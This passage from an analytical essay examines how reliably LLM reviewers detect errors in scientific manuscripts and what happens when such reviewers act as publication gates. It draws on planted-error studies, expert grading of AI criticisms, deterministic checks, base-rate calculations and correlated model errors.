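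Scoring needs a strict rule, because a vague remark such as "some results seem inconsistent" could otherwise count as a detection. Alharbi's rule required a review to identify both where the error was and what was wrong. Pixtral-Large applied the rule, although it had also proposed the errors and was one of the two models under test. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements, about half of them detections, and disagreed with five. The overall detection rate was 12.1%. It should be about 10% if all five were wrongly credited detections, or about 26% if all five were detections that Pixtral-Large overlooked, so the models missed most of the errors in either case.

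A tester also has to count false alarms on unaltered papers, under the same instructions, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every planted error. Alharbi had both models review unaltered manuscripts, but used those reviews to study scores and reports no false-alarm rate. His verification prompt raised detection to 22.2% and may have raised false alarms too, but he ran it only on altered manuscripts.

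Counting false alarms is hard because unaltered work can contain real errors. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, noticed that an AI model's output kept conflicting with the boiling points in a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, then checked the original literature and found that the errors were in the database, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Published papers also contain errors, which Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to count in AI papers for *To Err Is Human*. Qazinform reports an average of 3.8 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, though these counts may include false alarms.

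An expert should check each objection to a control paper before anyone counts it as false. An alternative is to count only objections that report the planted error in the copy that doesn't contain it. This avoids most of the checking but ignores every other false criticism.

### Why one test found 12% and another 96%

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a study on medRxiv, which hosts medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The team gave 15 LLMs the papers from the 2008 experiment, in which 607 people reviewed three clinical trial reports without knowing that the reports contained planted errors. The comparison between Claude Opus 5.5's 96% and the human reviewers' 27% comes from this study. Geekweek reports that even the weakest model found more than half of the errors.

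| | Alharbi | Rust's team |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 15 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Papers | 55 machine-learning manuscripts | The 2008 papers, plus 58 trials published in 2026 |
| Planted errors | 145 contradictions within papers | 14 types of methodological error |
| Detection | 12.1%, or 22.2% with an instruction to verify | Over 50% for the weakest model and 96% for the best; up to 99% on the 2026 trials |
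| False alarms | No rate reported | 14–29% of cases in unaltered controls |

Memorisation probably does not explain the high rates. The models' training data could have included the 2008 papers and their errors, but most of the 58 newer trials came out after the training cutoff, and the models had no internet access during the test.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored each review against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written it, according to a Russian news report by Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. A smaller worry is that both judges come from Anthropic, which also makes the top scorer. The fixed key leaves less room for favouritism but doesn't rule it out.

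Newer models probably explain part of the gap between the two tests. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested LLMs on a checklist for reporting randomised trials. The models recognised items that a paper had reported well, but they did not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. The CONSORT task is much closer to the one Rust's team set than Alharbi's is, and the 2026 models did far better. The advantage extends to open-weight models, which found 66–89% of the errors in the newer test.

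The type of error also matters a great deal. Alharbi's two models had the following detection rates when they read only the text, with no special instruction to verify:

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08 | 67% | 28% |
| Number that contradicts the results or a table | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

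A reader can spot the first kind of error from a single sentence, but the other two require comparing passages that may be pages apart. Many of the errors in the clinical papers break well-known rules, such as those for assigning patients at random, so a reviewer that knows the rules may need only the methods section. Geekweek describes clinical trials as unusually well suited to automated checking because their methods follow strict patterns.

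Instructions had a smaller effect in Alharbi's test, but they were easy to add. Telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised detection from 11% to 22% for Qwen and from 18% to 25% for Pixtral when they received only the text. Supplying the figures under the ordinary prompt lowered detection to 6% for Qwen and 14% for Pixtral. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received, so a confident comment about a figure is poor evidence that one of these models processed it.

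These results can't show how much of the gap between 12% and 96% comes from the models and how much from the errors. Alharbi has released his benchmark, so someone could find out by running Claude Opus 5.5 on it.

The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between models because some human reviewers may have stopped at the first fatal flaw. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment, possibly the same one, in which reviewers found an average of three of nine planted errors and nearly a quarter found one or none. So most of them continued past the first error, but they may not have listed everything they noticed. LLMs can also draw on reporting standards that were not yet common in 2008.

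At the 27% detection rate, a gate is more likely to stop a paper with many serious errors than a paper with one. If a paper has nine serious errors and a reviewer has an independent 27% chance of noticing each, the reviewer will miss all nine only about 6% of the time, and noticing one may be enough to block the paper. If the paper has a single serious error, the same reviewer will miss it 73% of the time. Real reviewers' chances are not independent, since some read much more carefully than others, but a high detection rate still matters most for papers with only one serious error.

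Rust's team counted false alarms, which makes its result much more useful than a detection rate alone. Geekweek reports them in 14–29% of "cases" but doesn't say what a case is, and the seriousness of the rate depends on that. If a case is a paper, a gate that blocked every paper that drew an objection would block 14–29% of the control papers. If a case is one of the 14 error types checked in one paper, and false alarms are independent, the same gate would block 88–99% of the control papers.

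The models' most frequent objection to the unaltered trials, some of which appeared in leading medical journals, was that the conclusions went beyond the results, and some of those objections may be right. Гоменюк adds that an error in an article does not necessarily mean the underlying study is flawed, and suggests treating the models more like a spellchecker than a substitute for reviewers.

### What 45 scientists thought of individual criticisms

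Planted errors are artificial, and a reviewer that finds them may still fill the rest of its review with bad advice. There is some evidence that AI also finds real errors. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts. But such a survey doesn't count wrong criticisms.

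Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend a total of 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, so the study covers fields that the conference comparisons leave out.

Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models read the pre-review version of each manuscript, along with any figures, supplementary files and code, and could raise up to five criticisms. They could search the web, but Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' sites. This did not rule out contamination, because the papers appeared between 2020 and 2025 and their reviews are public.

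A grader first decided whether a criticism was correct and clear. If it was, the grader rated its significance from 0 to 2. If the criticism was at least marginally significant, the grader then decided whether it came with enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest significance and has enough evidence. The grader also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

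| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more significant on average. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human reviewers. For the other two models, the difference could be due to chance.

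Kim and colleagues consider the limit of five criticisms a stricter test for the models, but it could equally have helped the models by letting them leave out weak points. Human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms. The best human reviewers raised about twice as many serious and well-supported points as GPT-5.2. Graders marked 544 of their criticisms as fully positive, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. (Criticisms with two graders count twice in both totals.) An author with time for only a few comments might still prefer GPT-5.2.

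The evidence scores are also hard to compare because the prompt required the models to support every criticism with quotations and comments, while human reviewers had no such requirement. The format probably also revealed to the graders which criticisms came from a model.

The error rates matter more when a criticism can block a paper than when it is only advice. If GPT-5.2 makes four criticisms and each has an independent 86% chance of being correct, there is a 45% chance that at least one is wrong. If a gate blocks a manuscript until its author has satisfied every criticism, the author will therefore often have to make a change that the paper doesn't need.

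Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that the human reviews did not share. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms. The models had a limited grasp of the conventions in specialised fields, lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious ones. With the flood paper, for example, a model might request an analysis that is already in a supplementary file, or criticise a measure that hydrologists use routinely.

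AI reviewers also repeated each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers did. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs compared, and two human reviewers in about 3%. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and in a test on 164 labelled pairs it wrongly matched about 3% of the unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but the human figure is still uncertain because the error rate is as large as the figure itself. The difference is still large enough to suggest that three LLMs at a gate provide much less independent scrutiny than three people.

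Together, the three models commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers commented on, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the graders judged 82% of those correct. A test that counted every unmatched criticism as a false alarm would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

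### How far did the graders agree?

Two scientists independently graded 908 of the criticisms:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues overstate agreement on correctness and evidence when they call it almost perfect, because they rely on AC1, which is high whenever nearly all answers fall into one category. The agreement and kappa for correctness imply that each grader called about 11% of the criticisms incorrect. When one grader called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time, and for insufficient evidence the figure is about 18%.

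Despite this noise, averages over hundreds of criticisms can reveal differences between reviewers. But one expert's judgement that a particular criticism is wrong is too weak as evidence on its own for a gate's designers to conclude that an LLM reviewer made a mistake.

### Errors that a simple program can find

Catching some errors doesn't require an expert or an LLM. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes MedSci Skills, a toolkit for writing medical papers with LLMs. It includes 21 small programs that each check for a specific kind of defect and give the same answer on every run. If a check fails, the toolkit stops the manuscript from moving to the next stage.

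Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects, one at a time, mostly in files from three manuscripts that the toolkit had produced. The fixed checks found all 27. An LLM from the same family as the one that wrote the manuscripts found 11 when given a single prompt to list every problem.

| Type of defect | Planted | Found by fixed checks | Found by the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 3 | 1 |
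| Numbers and arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions that exceed the study design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style and generated code | 14 | 14 | 2 |

The total understates how well the LLM reviewed the science. Nine of the 14 defects in the last row were violations of style conventions, such as too many em dashes, which a general reviewer has no reason to treat as errors. The other five were in analysis code. Two of the citation defects were in the bibliography file, where a reviewer reading the manuscript's text could not see them. If the last row and those two citation defects are excluded, the LLM found 9 of the remaining 11.

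The fixed checks' perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Nam and colleagues wrote both the checks and the defects, and each defect belonged to a class that one of the checks was built to catch. They accurately describe the test as a challenge suite for known failures and don't claim that it represents the errors in real manuscripts. They also left out two planted errors that require an online lookup to detect: a fabricated DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) and a wrong author list. This is a significant gap, because fabricated citations are among the main reasons to have such checks.

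None of the checks raised its target alarm on the clean files, but one raised a false alarm while the toolkit was producing the original manuscripts. It required a table of patients grouped by exposure, but the study had grouped them by outcome. Nam and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the LLM raised, so the comparison covers detection only.

The test is still a good argument for giving certain questions to ordinary software:

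| Question | What a program can do | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited paper exist? | Look up its DOI and authors in a database | Whether it supports the sentence that cites it |
| Is the reported number right? | Compare it with the results file | Whether the analysis answers the question |
| Do the participant numbers add up? | Subtract the exclusions from the starting total | Whether the exclusions could bias the result |
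| Can someone else rerun the analysis? | Search the code for missing random seeds and paths to private folders | Whether the code implements the method in the paper |

Statcheck, a program that looks for inconsistent p-values, depends heavily on authors reporting their statistics in a specific format, according to *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*. An LLM can help by finding the relevant numbers in free text and passing them to a program to compare, but the program won't check any number the LLM overlooks.

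Fixed checks can sometimes catch an overclaim too. One of the toolkit's own manuscripts used predictive language in its conclusion, although the study had measured people at only one point in time. A check that compares the study's design with the conclusion's vocabulary flagged this, and the revised version claimed only an association. The check could miss an overclaim that used none of the expected words.

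### Does the evidence support the claim?

Claim authorisation often starts with tracing a statement to its source. Nam and colleagues used a script to extract 249 claims from their three manuscripts, 136 of them numerical. Of the numerical claims, 74 exactly matched a value in a stored results table, 48 matched only partly, because the text had rounded or derived the number, and 14 had no match. A fixed check could therefore fully trace 54% of the numerical claims, or 30% of all claims.

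A claim can be false even when its number exactly matches one in the results table. If the flood paper's table gives 91% for one river and 84% for all rivers, the sentence "the model found 91% of flooded pixels across all rivers" is false, although 91% is in the table. Someone has to check that the number measures what the sentence describes.

A more ambitious approach is to repeat the work. Researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks, rerun experiments where possible, and compare the results. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 papers and more than 80% of the claims in eight, according to Qazinform. A failure could mean that the claim is wrong, the paper omits a necessary detail, or the agent made a mistake. Until people check a sample of the failures,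 these figures don't give an error rate for the papers or the agents.

None of these tests measures how often an LLM is right when it decides that evidence supports a scientific claim. The LLM in the MedSci Skills test caught a conclusion that went too far for the study's design, but that was one planted defect. Rust's team found that LLMs often object to the conclusions of published trials, but we can't tell from the number of objections how many are justified.

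A direct test would give the LLM reviewer pairs of claims and evidence and ask whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient. Several experts would have to label each pair without seeing the LLM's answer. The pairs should include claims that are only slightly too strong, such as one that extends a finding about one country's floods to a whole continent, because these are easy to write by accident and hard to notice.

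The experts may struggle with such pairs too. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study seldom agreed on which criticisms lacked evidence, and deciding whether a paper's claims have enough evidence is a similar task. If the experts disagree as often about scientific claims, the test will need several labels per pair and should include separate results for the pairs on which they agree.

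## How does a miscalibrated reviewer change what passes a gate?

What passes a gate depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer's error rates.

Suppose 1,000 manuscripts reach a gate controlled by The AI Scientist's reviewer, and 274 of them are sound. At the error rates that Yamada and colleagues measured on ICLR's 2025 papers, 52% for false passes and 17% for false blocks, it would pass 227 sound manuscripts and 378 unsound ones, so only 38% of the manuscripts it passed would deserve to pass. In general:

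share of passed work that is sound = b × (1 − B) / [b × (1 − B) + (1 − b) × F]

Here b is the base rate, B is the false block rate and F is the false pass rate. The table also applies the formula to the human committee from NeurIPS 2021, which had a false pass rate of 17% and a false block rate of 52%.

| Per 1,000 manuscripts | LLM reviewer, 274 sound | Human committee, 274 sound | LLM reviewer, 100 sound | Human committee, 100 sound |
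|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passed | 227 | 132 | 83 | 48 |
| Unsound, passed | 378 | 123 | 468 | 153 |
| Sound, blocked | 47 | 142 | 17 | 52 |
| Share of passed work that is sound | 38% | 52% | 15% | 24% |

The four error rates in the table were measured, and the other figures are calculated. The calculations treat a conference's decision as the test of whether a paper is sound, which is only roughly right. The LLM reviewer's two error rates also have wide margins of error. Its 38% would rise to 45% if both rates were at the favourable end of their margins, and fall to 32% if both were at the unfavourable end.

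The 27.4% base rate is the acceptance rate that ICLR (2026) reports for its latest conference, which accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions. That total includes 5,042 submissions that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers rejected for breaking the rules. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the acceptance rate was 38.9%, and using that base rate raises the LLM reviewer's 38% to 50%. Anyone doing this calculation has to decide which manuscripts count as reaching the gate.

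A gate multiplies the odds that a manuscript is sound by (1 − B) / F, whatever the base rate, where B is the share of sound manuscripts it blocks and F is the share of unsound ones it passes. The LLM reviewer multiplies the odds by 1.6 and the human committee by 2.8. If only 10% of incoming manuscripts are sound, a gate must multiply the odds by 81 for 90% of those it passes to be sound. A reviewer that blocks 17% of sound work would need a false pass rate of about 1% to do that.

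Much of the LLM reviewer's disadvantage comes from its acceptance threshold. In the smaller test by Yamada and colleagues, instructing the reviewer to reject when uncertain sharply cut false passes but left the AUC unchanged at 0.70. If 274 of 1,000 manuscripts were sound, the instruction would raise the share of passed manuscripts that are sound from 42% to 55%, but the gate would block 112 sound manuscripts instead of 41.

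### From conference papers to machine-written drafts

A reviewer validated on conference papers may perform worse on papers from an AI writing system, partly because fewer of them are sound. People chose three of 37 write-ups for The AI Scientist's workshop test, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. Many of the write-ups were versions of the same experiment, so these numbers don't give a base rate, but they suggest that a 27% base rate is optimistic for a gate with a main-conference standard.

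The error rates may change too. In papers written by people, poor science often comes with poor writing, so a reviewer can catch some unsound work from the prose. A language model writes fluently whether or not the experiment worked. If losing that cue raised the false pass rate from 52% to 70%, and 10% of the drafts were sound, only 12% of the passed drafts would be sound, so the gate would barely improve on passing every draft.

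In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by LLMs and 49% of papers written by people. The gap alone doesn't prove favouritism, because the LLM-written papers could have been better.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tried to separate the two explanations using over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews people had written with an LLM's help. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviewers who used an LLM scored unassisted papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. After controlling for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not an LLM had helped write them. They also found that LLM-assisted papers were more often weak, which can make this leniency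 look like a preference for LLM-assisted writing.

Whether the reviewer favours the author's style or is lenient towards weak work, a gate that receives mostly weak machine-written drafts will pass too many of them. Disguising the style might reduce the favouritism, but it would not make the reviewer less lenient towards weak work.

The false pass rate could also be lower on machine-written drafts. Many papers that a conference rejects come close to acceptance, and a draft with a broken experiment may be easier to reject than those. Finding out requires a labelled sample of the drafts that reach the gate.

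### What a fixed threshold does to odd scores

Boos proposes a gate that requires a mean score of at least 3.5 out of 5. Suppose six manuscripts deserve the scores in the first column below, so that only the last two should pass. The other columns show three reviewers that rank the manuscripts perfectly but use the scale differently. Two of them bunch their scores, one around 4 and the other around 3, so that each score is only a quarter as far from that value as it should be. Passing scores are in bold.

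| Deserved score | Half a point too high | Bunched around 4 | Bunched around 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | **3.6** | 2.9 |
| 3.1 | **3.6** | **3.8** | 3.0 |
| 3.3 | **3.8** | **3.8** | 3.1 |
| **3.7** | **4.2** | **3.9** | 3.2 |
| **4.5** | **5.0** | **4.1** | 3.4 |

A uniform upward shift in scores lets through manuscripts just below the threshold but still stops the worst ones, so the harm depends on how many manuscripts fall just below it. Even a small shift can matter at a busy conference. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which AI-assisted ICLR reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

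A reviewer that compresses its scores into a narrow range can pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on which side of the threshold the scores fall. It can also disable other rules without anyone noticing. Boos's minimum of 2 for each criterion stopped the flood paper, which had a 1.7 among its high scores. A reviewer that bunches its scores around 4 would turn the 1.7 into 3.4. The minimum would never apply, and the paper would pass with a mean of 3.9.

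Moving the threshold to 4.0, 3.9 and 3.1 respectively would correct the three invented reviewers. But where scores are bunched, the best manuscript that should fail and the worst that should pass are only 0.1 points apart, so ordinary variation between runs could swap them. Compression can be worse in real reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings in reviews written entirely by an LLM were too compressed to distinguish good papers from bad ones, though the problem was much smaller when people used an LLM to help with a review.

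The text of a review can also be inflated, which matters if another model reads the text to make the decision. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, 47 of Llama's 50 reviews contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication", although the prompt did not require a decision. So did 16 of GPT's 50 reviews, 21 of Qwen's 50 and 44 of 192 human reviews.

Overconfidence is harmful when a gate uses the reviewer's stated confidence to decide which verdicts a person checks. Suppose the LLM decides alone whenever it reports at least 90% confidence. A calibrated reviewer might report 90% confidence in 40 of 100 verdicts, get about 4 of those wrong, and send the other 60 to a person. An overconfident reviewer might report 90% confidence in all 100 and get 30 wrong, and no person would check any of the verdicts.

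### Adding a second gate

Suppose a second LLM reviewer with the same error rates checks every manuscript that the first one passes. If their errors are independent, an unsound manuscript passes both with a chance of 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%. If they make identical errors, the chance stays at 52% and the second gate changes nothing. For cases in between, with r as the correlation between the two reviewers' errors:

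chance that an unsound manuscript passes both = F² + r × F × (1 − F)

| Correlation of errors | Unsound work passing both | Sound work passing both | Share of passed work that is sound, from a base rate of 27.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 69% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 72% | 46% |
| 0.77 | 46% | 80% | 39% |
| 1 | 52% | 83% | 38% |

The correlations in the two middle rows come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The third row only illustrates how little a second gate might add, because forecasting errors are not pass-or-fail verdicts.

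A majority vote is an even weaker safeguard here. If three reviewers each pass 52% of unsound manuscripts, 53% of those manuscripts will get at least two passes, even if the reviewers' errors are independent. Voting amplifies the more likely verdict, and these reviewers are more likely to pass an unsound manuscript than to reject it.

Multiple-choice tests provide much more evidence on shared errors than manuscripts do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. But the models' errors were more alike when both models were more accurate or came from the same company, so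 using two of the best models gives less protection than it seems to.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

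Judging job applications is closer to reviewing. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, errors had a correlation of about 0.65. In the study where scientists graded criticisms of *Nature* papers, AI reviewers also repeated each other's points far more often than human reviewers did. None of this measures how often two LLM reviewers wrongly pass the same manuscript. A system's operators could measure that by running both reviewers on manuscripts that experts have judged unsound and counting how many both pass.

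Shared errors can also look like self-preference. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The models that draft and review a paper may likewise make the same mistake about, say, which statistical test suits flood data. The reviewer would then approve the mistake even if it had no preference for its own style.

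### When LLM committees agree

Zhao and colleagues present agreement between LLMs as a strength. To check the reviewing part of APRES, they imitated the NeurIPS experiments with four models: o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model repeatedly compared two papers, along with reviews based on the APRES criteria, and picked the better one. A chess-style rating system then ranked the papers using up to 20,000 comparisons. Each "committee" accepted the top 25%.

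Models from the same family disagreed less than those from different families, and many pairs of models disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method gives a more reliable signal of quality than human review.

The experiment shows that the method is repeatable, but it gives the LLMs several advantages over human committees. Every LLM committee uses the same review criteria and accepts the same share of papers, so the committees can't differ in strictness. If the comparisons covered the whole test set, each paper was compared about 15 times, whereas a human committee usually has only a few reviews per paper.

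More importantly, a reviewer can be perfectly consistent while wrongly passing the same unsound papers every time. The bottom row of the table for two gates shows this case, where the correlation is 1 and the second check adds nothing. The more closely two LLM committees agree because of shared habits, the less protection a writing system gets from using both.

Some pairs of models from different families disagreed more often than committees choosing at random, which would disagree on 37.5% of papers. If both models' choices had tracked the same kind of quality, with unrelated errors, they should have disagreed less often than that, so at least one model in each of these pairs was probably rewarding something else.

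In a separate analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that papers with higher ratings were more likely to have been accepted by their conferences. This is better evidence that the rankings are correct because it compares them with the conferences' decisions, not just with other model outputs. However, the papers and decisions were public and may have been in the models' training data.

### One wrong claim, three sections

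Suppose a drafting model writes that the flood model found 91% of flooded pixels across all rivers, when the right figure is 84%. The LLM reviewer authorises the claim because the results table lists 91%, though only for one river.

In the discussion, the drafting model then compares the 91% with a rival method's 88% and concludes that the new method is better. In the abstract, this becomes a recommendation that flood agencies adopt the method. A reviewer that checks the abstract against the discussion will find that they agree, although the new method's correct figure is below 88%. Fixing the results section now would leave the recommendation in place, and a search for "91" won't find it because the recommendation doesn't contain the number.

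Nam and colleagues say they stop a manuscript at every failed check because errors compound when each later stage treats a flawed file as correct. They measured how many planted defects their checks caught, but not how far an undetected defect spreads through later stages.

A log published by Yamada and colleagues contains a real example of the early steps. The AI Scientist had compared four ways of training an image classifier to ignore misleading cues. On one dataset, the Multi-Scale method had 71% accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, compared with 80–82% for the other three. The model that read the plots still described Multi-Scale as slightly better than the others, although its description of another plot mentioned a possible decline. The log's summary then credited Multi-Scale with improving robustness on that dataset. A writing model that relied on the summary instead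 of the stored numbers would have recommended the method that did worst there.

A paper contains many claims, so small risks add up. Suppose a manuscript has 20 claims and each has a 10% chance of being unsupported. If the reviewer catches 80% of unsupported claims, each claim has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of being unsupported and passing review. The chance that at least one unsupported claim passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

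| Unsupported claims the reviewer catches | Chance that at least one slips through | Average number that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.0 |
| 22.2% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 96% | 8% | 0.1 |

The 22.2% is Alharbi's detection rate with the instruction to verify, and the 96% is Claude Opus 5.5's rate on the 2008 medical papers. Both were measured on planted errors, so they may not apply to claim authorisation. The 10% and the 80% are invented.

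The middle column also assumes that the claims are independent, both in whether they are unsupported and in whether the reviewer catches them. Real errors cluster, as when one bug in the flood code corrupts six numbers. At the same overall error rate, clustering makes a manuscript less likely to contain any unsupported claim, but one that does will probably contain several. Clustering doesn't change the averages in the last column.

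### Sound work that never gets through

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would rank as the best reviewer in Yamada and colleagues' tests if judged by the share of passed work that is sound. If 274 of 1,000 manuscripts were sound, its measured error rates imply that 60% of the manuscripts it passed would be sound, compared with 52% for the human committee. But it would block 241 of the 274 sound manuscripts, and a gate's operators can't see this loss by inspecting only the manuscripts that pass.

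Adding gates increases the loss of sound work. If each gate independently blocks 17% of sound work, 69% survives two gates and 39% survives five. The loss is smaller when reviewers share errors, because the second reviewer mostly blocks what the first has already stopped. Adding independent reviewers therefore lowers the false pass rate but increases false blocks, unless each reviewer becomes more lenient.

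Similarly, if a reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of supported claims, a manuscript with the 20 claims above has a 60% chance of having at least one stopped in error.

False blocks are also hard to find afterwards. When only 10% of manuscripts are sound, the LLM reviewer in the first table blocks 449 manuscripts, 17 of which are sound. Someone who reads 20 of the blocked manuscripts has a 46% chance of finding none of the 17 sound ones. Under the opt-in policy that Boos proposes, the system returns a manuscript without creating any human record. Boos sees this as protection for authors, since no editor will hold the failure against them later, but it also prevents editors from noticing a pattern of wrong rejections.

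A check that relies on what papers normally look like is especially likely to wrongly flag unusual work. ICLR's software for finding references to nonexistent papers raised many false alarms, including for real papers whose non-English titles had been translated by the authors citing them. Automatic rejection would have punished some authors for citing foreign literature. Instead, at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal.

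An LLM reviewer can penalise caution in a similar way. *Style over Substance?* used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a more hesitant or a more confident style while preserving their content. All six LLM reviewers scored the hesitant versions lower than the originals, and two scored the confident versions higher. The hesitant versions used about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, so this was a strong intervention. They also scored lowest on an automatic check of whether the content had stayed the same, and some of the rewriting may have weakened the claims themselves.

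Still, wrongly blocking a cautious paper creates a worrying incentive to overstate its claims. For example, a careful author might write that the flood method "may work on other rivers", and the reviewer might score the paper just below the threshold. If the author or the system then changes "may work" to "works", the manuscript passes with an unsupported claim that it didn't contain before the false block.

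Criteria can also work against unfashionable topics. The criteria that APRES found with o1 include whether a problem is currently "of high interest to the research community". This makes sense for predicting citations, but at a gate for soundness it would count against a correct paper on a neglected question. Zhao and colleagues warn that APRES could make scientific writing more uniform and disadvantage research communities unlike those it learned from.

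An author rejected by one journal can usually try another, but this helps less if every journal uses a similar reviewer. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen LLM to select the top quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But when models are similar, an applicant rejected by one can be rejected by all of them, and the same could happen to a sound but unusual paper.

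### A research finding that rests on the reviewer

Yamada and colleagues also used the AI Scientist's reviewer to score papers the system produced with 11 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the correlation was statistically significant. Yamada and colleagues take this as a strong sign that future versions of the system will be much more capable.

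The rising scores suggest that the papers became scientifically better, but this inference assumes that the reviewer makes the same kinds of error on papers from old and new models. A reviewer that scored every paper two points too high would not change the trend. But a reviewer that gave higher scores for better prose would produce a rising trend if newer models wrote better, even if their experiments had not improved. This reviewer receives neither the code nor the experiment logs, so it cannot check the experiments directly.

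Other errors could hide part of a real improvement. If the reviewer behaves like the marking models in the multiple-choice study, it will overrate papers from models weaker than itself and underrate papers from stronger ones, which would flatten the trend. Favouring models from its own company could steepen or flatten the trend, since OpenAI made the reviewer, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3.

The sample is also small, with each model's average based on three or six papers developed from three ideas. In a related test of whether more computing power improves the papers, the reviewer scored six papers five times each for every setting, and Yamada and colleagues calculated the standard error from all 30 scores. Repeated reviews of one paper give little information about how other papers would score, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

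Newer models quite likely do write better papers, since they are better at coding and following long instructions. The claim that recent papers approach workshop standard is shakier, because it requires the scores themselves to be accurate, as well as their order. The only outside check on the accuracy of the scores is the workshop's own review of three hand-picked manuscripts. A stronger test would give people access to the code and have them score papers from old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one.

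## What happens when the system revises until the reviewer approves?

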